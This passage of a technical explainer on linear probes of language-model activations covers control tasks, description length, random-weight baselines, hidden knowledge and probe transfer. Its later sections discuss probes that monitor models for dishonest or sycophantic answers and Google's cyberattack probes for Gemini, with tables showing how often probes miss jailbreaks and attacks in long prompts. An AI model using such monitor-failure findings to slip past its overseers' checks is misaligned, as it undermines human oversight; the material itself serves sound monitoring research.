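Swapping components reduces this risk because each new value comes from a real input, but the combination of values may still be unnatural. Suppose that, among the eight statements, the base is the false one at (3, 4) and the source is the true one at (6, 0). Swapping the component along the difference of means gives (6, 4). Both numbers occur in real true statements, but not together. The first number minus the second is 2 for the edited activation, compared with −1 or 1 for every false statement and 4 or 6 for every true one.

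The outcome now depends on how the network classifies the activation. The difference-of-means probe classifies (6, 4) as true, and the maximum-margin probe classifies it as false. If the network used the maximum-margin rule, the swap would not change its answer, even though the difference-of-means direction separates the two class averages.

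## What probe accuracy shows about a network's knowledge

High accuracy on new examples shows that the labels are linearly decodable from the network's activations, but not how much the network contributed to that accuracy. The probe may have learned the answers from its labelled examples, or the property may be easy to decode from any large set of numbers computed from the input, even those of an untrained network. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a network can encode a property in a form the probe can't decode.

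### Random tags as a control

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word from the activations can memorise its tag, even if the activations contain nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes can memorise this way in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe has to memorise these tags word by word, but it can still do well on new sentences if their words appeared in training. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

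The table shows results for ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo has an embedding layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and two layers above it, where a word's vector also depends on the rest of the sentence. These probes read the first of those two layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
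| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units to the linear probe improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Linear probes memorise less than probes with hidden units, but they still memorised a lot of the random tags.

Comparing layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first context layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the word's identity is easier to read there.

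A control has to test for the particular shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

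Some controls are too easy to pass. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped whole sets of labels between sequences. On a task of telling whether a count was odd or even, the control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real ones scored at least 0.9997. But labels shuffled this way follow no rule that carries over to new sequences, so no probe could have learned to predict them there. The control can catch a leak between training and test data, but it can't measure the kind of memorisation that worried Hewitt and Liang.

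*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions how to interpret selectivity. Its method prompts a model for the tag instead of training a separate classifier, and it scored 74.48 percent on random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the paper, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. The likely problem is the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. A random tag depends on the word, and the activations contain the word's identity, so the network also contributes to the score. Barez and colleagues therefore treat low selectivity as leaving the question open.

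### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort needed to reach a probe's accuracy. Their measure is the number of bits that a person with both the activations and the labels must send so that another person with only the activations can reconstruct the labels.

If a sender and a receiver have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, the ideal code for that label takes −log₂ p bits. A good probe therefore lets the sender transmit the labels in few bits. But the receiver doesn't have the probe at the start, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate the probe.

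The online code measures the probe's complexity indirectly. The sender first transmits a small block of labels uncompressed, using log₂ K bits per label for K classes. The sender and receiver each train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all the labels have been sent.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels in two classes. If a probe needs 10 examples before it gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, the total code length is 10 + 990 × 0.074, or about 83 bits. If it needs 500 examples to reach the same level, the total is about 537 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same.

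Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent), but the description length was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

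Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed reversed the ranking of ELMo's two context layers by accuracy but not by description length.

### Networks with random weights

Another control keeps the real labels and replaces the network. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings but gave the layers above them random weights. They then trained probes on several tasks, including predicting parts of speech and phrase types.

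| | Embedding layer | First context layer, random | First context layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, accuracy | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Parts of speech, online code | 462 kbit | 294 kbit | 192 kbit |
| Phrase types, accuracy | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Phrase types, online code | 1,149 kbit | 1,081 kbit | 570 kbit |

For parts of speech, random weights gave about two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy over the embedding layer. Even a random layer mixes in information about neighbouring words, which are good clues to a word's part of speech. For phrase types, random weights gave only about a sixth of the improvement. The 97.8 percent accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence of what these layers learned than the 86.4 percent accuracy on phrase types.

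### Whether class means avoid the problem

A difference-of-means probe doesn't search for weights that fit its training labels, so it has less freedom to fit them than a probe trained on a loss. It can still reproduce random labels when there are few examples.

Suppose an activation has d independent numbers with equal variance, and the labels of n training examples are coin tosses. Each example pulls its own class mean slightly towards itself, so the probe classifies more than half of its training examples correctly. The expected share is about

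Φ(√(d/n))

where Φ is the normal probability function used earlier. With 4,096 numbers and 500 examples, that is 99.8 percent. With 8,000 examples it falls to 76 percent, whereas some linear classifier would still fit all 8,000 random labels with a probability of about 98 percent. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, which lowers the figures for class means but generally not the one for the best linear classifier.

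Neither probe would beat chance on new examples here, because these labels follow no pattern. Hewitt and Liang's random tags can be predicted for new occurrences of a word, because every occurrence gets the same tag. The mean for a random tag would average the activations of many unrelated words, and common words would dominate it. A class-mean probe would therefore probably memorise the tags of fewer words than logistic regression would, but Hewitt and Liang tested only trained probes.

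Class means also don't rule out success on an untrained network. Take the earlier problem of whether two numbers match, which no linear classifier can solve. Now add a layer of four ReLU units that compute x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂, and replace negative results with zero:

| Activation | Label | Output of the new layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 |
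| (1, −1) | no | (0, 0, 2, 0) | −2 |
| (−1, 1) | no | (0, 0, 0, 2) | −2 |

The class means are now (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Scoring each output along the difference between the means, (1, 1, −1, −1), classifies all four cases correctly. The layer doesn't need training. If it is wide enough, the class means will separate the labels in the same way even when its weights are random.

### Random features and smooth targets

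Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a general version of this result. They consider factors behind an image, such as the position of each object, and ask whether a linear probe could recover them from random features of the image. With a suitable kind of random feature, a linear readout with an average squared error of at most ε exists, except with probability q, once the number of features d satisfies

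d ≥ k K² R² / (ε q)

Here k is the number of factors, K is the largest size of any feature, and R measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the image. R is small when the factors change smoothly with the image.

The proof treats each factor as a weighted average over every possible random feature. Drawing d features at random gives an estimate of that average whose squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d, as with any sample.

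Some probes can still be meaningful despite this result, because it guarantees only that good weights exist. A researcher may not be able to find them with a limited number of examples. R could also be very large for a property such as the truth of a sentence, since changing one word can make a true sentence false.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to distinguish between two kinds of network that could both allow a perfect probe. In one kind, the factors account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, the factors account for very little of it, and most of the variation is curved structure that the probe ignores.

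Reverse predictivity measures how well a linear function of the factors predicts the activations, as the share of the activations' variance it explains. Suppose an activation contains two factors and 998 unrelated numbers, all with the same variance. A probe can recover both factors perfectly, but the factors explain only 0.2 percent of the variance.

With two classes of equal size, this share depends only on the class means and the total variance:

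¼|δ|² / total variance

where δ is the difference of means. For the eight statements in the earlier worked example, it is 6.25/11.25, or 0.56. The two probes for those statements were 45 degrees apart, but the reverse score is the same for both, because it describes the activations rather than a probe. The score also has a ceiling, since one label can't explain more variance than the largest principal component does. Here the ceiling is 0.83.

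Spectral concentration measures how much of each top principal component is linear in the factors, using as many components as there are factors and scaling them to equal variance. The last diagnostic, transfer, tests whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested these three diagnostics on a simulated network with two factors. By a width of about 100, decoding was nearly perfect even with random weights. At a width of 1,024, decoding was perfect for all versions of the network, but the reverse score was about 0.2 with random weights, 0.78 after ordinary training and 0.99 after training with a penalty on the weights. The other two diagnostics worked less well on wide networks. With random weights, spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024, and transfer scores almost matched those of the trained networks.

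They then drew simple scenes of people and animals in two visual styles, with 12 position coordinates that they knew exactly. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, an image network trained without labels, with the same network before training. R² is the share of variance explained.

| | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Positions predicted from activations (R²) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Activations predicted from positions (R²) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
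| The same, as a share of the ceiling (one style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Top 32 components, average share linear in positions | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The 0.33 is partly due to the probe's settings, since choosing the ridge penalty by cross-validation raised it to 0.66. The trained network does better than the random one on every measure, but positions still explain less than a fifth of the variance in its activations. The probe also transfers less well than one would expect from the correlations. Its outputs had the wrong scale in the new style, and after Kutluozen and colleagues corrected this, R² was still only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

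Better decoding didn't always come with a higher reverse score. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the decoding score rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. On two standard sets of generated images, the trained network decoded the factors better than the random one but had a lower reverse score.

A network that serves many purposes has to encode many things, so any one of them may explain little of the variance, and a low reverse score is not in itself a fault. Kutluozen and colleagues warn that the measure underrates factors on directions with little variance. A low score does rule out the claim that a probed property is one of the main ways the network organises its inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues also expect interventions along low-scoring directions to work less reliably on unfamiliar data, but they did not test this.

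### When a probe finds nothing

A network might encode a property by distance from a centre. For example, calm messages might have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and angry ones (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Both class means are then (0, 0), so the difference of means gives no direction, and LDA and logistic regression do no better than a constant prediction.

The classes can still be told apart easily by the squared length of the activation, which is 1 for every calm message and 9 for every angry one. A later layer could compute this value. MASC also fails here because it compares only angles, but a probe that fits a separate covariance for each class would succeed. A failed probe, even a non-linear one, therefore rules out only the codes that it could have detected.

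Linear probes can fail even when the class means differ. For example, suppose the one-dimensional activations are the numbers from 0 to 9 and the classes are "even" and "odd". The means are 4 and 5, but the classes alternate along the line, so no cut-off classifies more than six of the ten numbers correctly.

In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained several language models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and examined their embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. In every model, numbers with different last digits had different average embeddings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings but stayed at chance on those of an LSTM, an older design.

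The LSTM's class means were further apart than the transformer's, but its embeddings also varied much more within each class along the same directions. Along the best direction, the LSTM's ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundredth of the transformer's. A difference between class means is therefore not enough to show that a property is linearly decodable.

### Measuring separation directly

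Researchers can also study how the classes lie without first choosing a probe. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, did this partly because the accuracy of a single type of classifier could vary by about 8 percent between training runs. Their method groups the activations into clusters:

1. Start with every example as its own cluster.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label and merge them.
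3. Undo the merge if the new cluster's convex hull, the smallest convex region containing its points, overlaps a cluster with another label.
4. Repeat until no more merges are possible.

If DirectProbe ends with one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the training data. In the example with calm and angry messages, it ends with one calm cluster and two angry ones, because joining the angry clusters would enclose the calm messages. DirectProbe therefore finds structure that the class means don't capture.

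The number of clusters can make classes look harder to separate than they are, though. On a part-of-speech task with 17 tags, four of five language models produced exactly 17 clusters, while RoBERTa-large produced 1,487. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97 percent of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so a few hard-to-separate examples must have broken up the clusters. A low count can also mislead, because almost any labels, even random ones, will produce one cluster each if there are more dimensions than examples.

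The distance between clusters is more informative. Zhou and Srikumar found that it rose and fell across BERT's layers roughly in step with the best classifier's accuracy, and that fine-tuning BERT on a task increased both. They calculated the distance by training a support vector machine and doubling its margin, so the method still partly relies on trained classifiers.

In *METAPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2023) later used the clusters to predict what trained classifiers would output, right or wrong. They trained 1,010 classifiers on each combination of dataset and language model. The geometric patterns that predicted the classifiers' choices also held for tasks and models left out of the fitting.

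Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, measured how tightly a network packs its classes. They treat the activations of each class as a region, called a manifold, and estimate how few dimensions would be enough to separate the regions under random two-way groupings of the classes. The manifold capacity is the number of classes divided by that number of dimensions. It is approximately

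(1 + 1/R²) / D

where R is the size of a region relative to its distance from the origin and D is the number of directions in which it effectively varies. If R is 1 and D is 10, the capacity is 0.2, so each class needs about five dimensions. Halving R raises the capacity to 0.5, or two dimensions per class.

These measures can help explain a change in probe accuracy. Chou and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10, varying how strongly training changed their features, and then trained linear probes to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Stronger feature learning raised probe accuracy at first, but accuracy dropped sharply in the networks whose features changed most. Accuracy alone wouldn't have distinguished the two causes of this drop. In one type of network the regions had become larger, and in another they varied in more directions.

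Both methods still need labels to define the classes. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) looked for peaks in the density of the activations without using labels, then used labels to see what each peak contained. In ResNet-152, an image classifier, the activations formed a single peak at layer 34. Separate peaks for animals and objects appeared at layer 97, and peaks for individual classes appeared only around layer 140. These changes are more abrupt than the steady improvement that Alain and Bengio's probes showed in ResNet-50, so classes can become gradually easier to separate long before they form clusters.

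Missing peaks don't show that information is absent either. Doimo found that the peaks in an image network trained without labels didn't match the usual image categories, but an activation's nearest neighbours in the middle layers often belonged to the same category as the activation itself.

### Facts that a model does not state

Researchers have also used probes to argue that a language model knows facts that it fails to state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a definition of knowledge based on ranking. For each question, the researchers paired every correct answer they collected with every incorrect one. A method's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the correct answer higher.

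One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58, which makes the question harder. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Gemma-2-9B's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, its responses ranked five correctly. A logistic regression probe on its activations ranked all eight correctly.

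Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when a score computed from its activations beats every score based on its output probabilities. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each and adding the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. A probe on the activations beat the best output-based score by an average of 40 percent in relative terms (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama-3-8B.

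For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This would be hard to explain if the probe simply scored answers by how likely the model was to write them. In practice, though, using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, because the correct answer was often not among them.

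Correctly ranking answers to one question is stronger evidence of knowledge than classifying separate statements as true or false. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe could do well on separate statements by detecting when the model is uncertain. A model can also encode that an answer is wrong without encoding which answer is right.

The comparison still favours the probe in two ways. The probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the output-based scores had no such training. The experiment could also test only a few output-based scores, although the definition covers every possible one. A better way of questioning the model might close some of the gap.

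Researchers therefore have to show that a trained probe didn't get the answers from its labelled examples. They need to test it on facts it has not seen, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on suitable random labels, a probe trained on an untrained network, and a classifier that sees only the text. A probe with hidden layers, or a quadratic one such as MASC, needs to beat these controls by a larger margin because it can do more of the computation itself.

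Memorisation is less of a concern for a probe built from class means, but the probe's direction could partly reflect a correlated property, such as how famous a name is. Ruling out fame would require showing that the probe still ranks the correct answer first when the wrong answers are just as famous.

None of these controls tests whether the information behaves like a belief. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question and did not check related facts. If the information that Paris is the capital of France behaves like a belief, the model should also rank France first when asked which country Paris is in, and changing the activation along the probe's direction should change both answers.

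## How the probes perform with few examples and on new data

A probe usually works best on examples like the ones it was built from. A probe for detecting falsehoods or cyberattacks also needs to work on other topics, writing styles and much longer texts, and there may be only a few examples to build it from. On language models, probes built from class means have often done about as well as logistic regression under these conditions, but few of the comparisons treated both probes equally.

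### From one kind of statement to another

In an early comparison on three sizes of LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark tried logistic regression, the difference of means, and contrast-consistent search, which uses pairs of opposite statements but no truth labels. They built each probe from 80 percent of one collection of statements, such as those about cities, and tested it on the other collections. The collections ranged from 354 statements about Spanish words to almost 32,000 factual claims.

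The difference of means was less accurate on average than the other two methods in the 7-billion-parameter model, but about as accurate in the 13B and 70B models. In these larger models, all three kinds of probe were more than 95 percent accurate on the Spanish words when built only from "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers.

Accuracy also depended on which statements were used to build the probe. In the 13B model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, so a probe built from one set could label true statements in the other as false and false ones as true. Building probes from statements together with their opposites improved average accuracy on other data.

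Marks and Tegmark centred the activations and used probes without a constant term. If a test set has equal numbers of true and false statements and is centred on its own mean, a boundary at zero falls midway between the two class means. Accuracy then measures how well the direction transfers, but not whether a threshold chosen on the old data would work on the new data.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared logistic regression, the difference of means, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network as probes on eight Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built each probe from affirmative statements on one of six topics and tested it on the same statements with "not" added. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

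By this low standard, the probes still failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The four kinds of probe differed very little in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on negated statements came from the models rather than the probes. The trend supports this, although a probe with an AUROC only slightly above 0.5 would be of little use for detecting falsehoods.

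In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe also beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on three topics they did better with "and" than with "or". Bao and colleagues report that probes built from plain statements also transferred well to question answering.

On statements about animals, every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 when the network had its trained weights. When the network had random weights, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.58 and the others scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Truth is therefore unlike parts of speech, which a probe can often read from an untrained network.

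Transfer has limits even in a large model. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each kind had about 1,200 statements, except ethical truth, which had 4,000. The probes did transfer well between these kinds, and one trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

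The same probes did little better than chance on two sets of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one set, the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as a lie. A probe trained on this second set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it ranked most pairs backwards.

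But one probe trained on all the data together did well on every set. So one direction works for all of them, even though training on a single set didn't find it.

### Medical questions in new styles and from new sources

Transfer tests usually change several things at once. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* separates three of them: writing style, medical specialty and the source of the questions.

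The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and gave each one a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote them in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. The researchers built each probe from 400 of the questions in textbook style, which gave 800 training examples, and tested it on the other 100 questions in every style.

| Model | Logistic regression, AUROC on textbook style | Average drop in other styles, logistic regression | Average drop, difference of means |
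|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.045 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.126 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | 0.104 | 0.101 |

The difference of means lost less than logistic regression in every model. On clinical notes, the hardest style, its AUROC was also higher, by 0.070 on average, so a lower starting point alone would not explain its smaller drop there.

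The researchers suggest that the ridge penalty made logistic regression rely too much on the textbook examples. But a larger penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means, so the result suggests the penalty was too small. The earlier example of truth and statement length shows how too small a penalty can hurt performance on new data.

The choice of layer favoured logistic regression, because the researchers picked the layer where it scored highest on the test examples and used the same layer for the difference of means. Layer choice can matter more than the type of probe here. The average drop for logistic regression ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 under three rules for choosing the layer, while the two probes' average drops differed by 0.020.

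Logistic regression's score fell by only 0.031 when the researchers trained it on seven medical specialties and tested it on eight others. It fell more when the questions came from a different source, by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

Question format doesn't explain the larger loss. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format barely changed the AUROC, from 0.561 to 0.559. The researchers suspect that the exams' wrong answers differ in some important way, but they inferred this by elimination and did not test it. They report these results only for logistic regression, so probes based on class means might have lost more or less.

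On 84 questions that real patients posted to an online forum, the probes scored 0.695 in Qwen and 0.680 in Llama, but only 0.606 and 0.542 in the two Gemma models.

AUROC also doesn't show whether a cut-off chosen for one style of writing works for another. In one model, the best cut-off for the probe's output ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, so a user who kept the old cut-off could misclassify many new examples.

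### How tuning affects the comparison

Ying and colleagues chose logistic regression for their truth probes after comparing it with the difference of means and LDA. They judged the probes by average AUROC when transferred between kinds of truth, so the choice is some evidence in favour of logistic regression. But they compared the three methods only at the five layers that had worked best with logistic regression, and the difference of means might have done better at a layer they had ruled out. After the comparison, they tried six penalties for logistic regression, from 10⁻⁶ to 10,000.

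Bao and colleagues chose layers without training a probe, by finding where the variance between the class means was largest relative to the variance within each class. This measure is closer to what a difference-of-means probe uses, so it may have favoured that probe.

The size of the penalty can change what a study concludes about a model. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. In the 70B model, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training and 0.62 afterwards. In two Qwen models, the corresponding drop in similarity between sycophancy and other kinds of truth appeared only with a penalty of 1, not with the 10⁻⁴ the researchers used for their main results.

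The best evidence for trained probes is the RAPTOR comparison, in which the test data resembled the training data. The best evidence for class means comes from the clinical notes and from networks trained on mostly wrong labels, but in both cases the competing logistic regression probe had no tuned penalty. A fairer comparison would tune the penalty, use the best layer for each probe, and test both on a new kind of data.

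### Grammar from class means

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used the difference of means to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They tested 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They built each probe from 1,600 sentences and repeated this 100 times with different random samples.

A probe counted as a success if it beat probes built from shuffled labels by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. Li and Kim based this margin on a control. "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" are identical up to the verb, so a probe on the word before the verb should detect no difference. Probes on such words scored between 2.62 points below the shuffled baseline and 1.65 points above it.

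The class means separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of models. Probes built from one grammatical rule often worked on other rules, and to some extent on other languages.

Li and Kim mention an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which used logistic regression and also found that models encode grammaticality. The two studies don't show which method is better, because Wang and colleagues made their ungrammatical sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A scrambled sentence may be much easier to detect than one with a single wrong verb ending. Li and Kim also used only each model's last hidden layer, so class means might have done better in the middle layers.

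### A handful of positive examples

Someone monitoring an AI system for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour but only a few of misbehaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* simulates this with two tasks. The first is detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 ordinary emails as negative examples. The second is detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 honest answers as negative examples.

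With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of each class. Averaged over the five best probes, AUROC rose by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

A difference-of-means probe would be expected to follow the same pattern. If both classes vary equally around their means, the expected squared error in the estimated difference is proportional to

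1/n₊ + 1/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Five of each gives 0.4. Five positives and 1,750 negatives give 0.201, about the same as ten of each. Extra negatives can therefore help as much as doubling a balanced dataset, but no more, and doubling matters less when there are already many examples.

The researchers also asked a language model to write extra positive examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real ones. Adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, probably because they began to detect the language model's writing style.

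The extra negatives helped less on new data. When the email probes were tested on text messages, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positive examples. But they lowered the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points.

Class means are useful here because they need no tuning. The researchers had so few positive examples that they did not want to set any aside for choosing a penalty, so they used a fixed one for logistic regression. They also tested a cosine-similarity probe that uses the class means, but averages over the five best probes don't show whether it beat logistic regression. They left the ordinary difference of means and LDA for future work.

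### Comparing two probes by their scores

Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine similarity between truth probes was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs where the probes transferred almost perfectly. Each activation vector in Llama-3.3-70B contains 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation between vectors lies along fewer than 200 directions. Weights along the remaining directions barely affect a probe's scores, but they count as much as any other weights in the cosine.

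Mahalanobis cosine similarity fixes this by weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For two probes u and v, it is

u·Σ_X v / √[(u·Σ_X u)(v·Σ_X v)]

where Σ_X is again the covariance of all the activations, here those of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

For example, suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The scores from the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) both depend almost entirely on the first number, because the second hardly varies. The probes' Mahalanobis cosine similarity is therefore 0.998, although they are nearly opposite by ordinary cosine similarity (−0.8).

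For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each and tested the first probe on the second dataset. They then fit a straight line relating the first probe's AUROC in that test to a measure of similarity between the two probes. The fit had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the test on three models and 24 datasets covering truth, gender and general language tasks. Mahalanobis cosine similarity gave an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition, while ordinary cosine similarity gave values between 0.06 and 0.72.

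They also worked out why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class. If the classes are the same size and the scores in each are Gaussian, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

Suppose the probe for the new dataset, called the reference, is an LDA probe and the classes there are far apart. The similarity between the transferred probe and the reference is then approximately

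s / √(4 + s²)

Both formulas rise quickly at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. The last column below lists the predictions from a straight line with slope 1/√π, or about 0.564.

| s | Similarity | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
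| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the reference separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are practically the same as the labels. The similarity is then the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true labels, so it rises and falls with AUROC.

Computing the similarity also requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can measure AUROC directly. So the similarity helps explain why a probe transfers, but it can't yet predict transfer to unlabelled data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest finding the reference with an unsupervised method instead.

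R² falls to 0.79 if the reference is a difference of means. The truth and length example shows why. A probe that uses only the second number has an AUROC of 0.5, because truth doesn't affect that number. But length affects both numbers, so the probe's scores have a correlation of 0.57 with those of the difference of means. The probe's scores have zero correlation with the LDA scores. The lower R² therefore shows that the difference of means is a poor reference, not that it transfers badly as a probe.

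R² also depends on which covariance is used. Using the within-class covariance instead of Σ_X reduced R² from 0.98 to 0.83. On the general language tasks, keeping only the variances and ignoring correlations reduced it from 0.936 to 0.002.

### Preparing probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google trained their cyberattack probes on 3,175 examples that included no very long prompts. They then tested the probes on changes in the data that a company expects in real use: long prompts, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

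They combined the error rates into a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The table shows some of the results. The last row is for a language model that read each prompt and judged whether it was an attack.

| Classifier | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed jailbreaks | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
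| Linear, mean of token scores | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Neither linear probe was good enough. Both were trained the same way and differ only in how they pool the token scores. The probe that takes the highest moving average caught nearly all the attacks in long prompts, but also flagged 75 percent of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8 percent for the probe that takes the mean. Computing the weights from class means would not solve the mean probe's problem with long prompts, which comes from averaging the token scores.

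Training an attention probe on long prompts solved the problem but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The probe with ten-token windows did almost as well after training only on short prompts, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments. Google used the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

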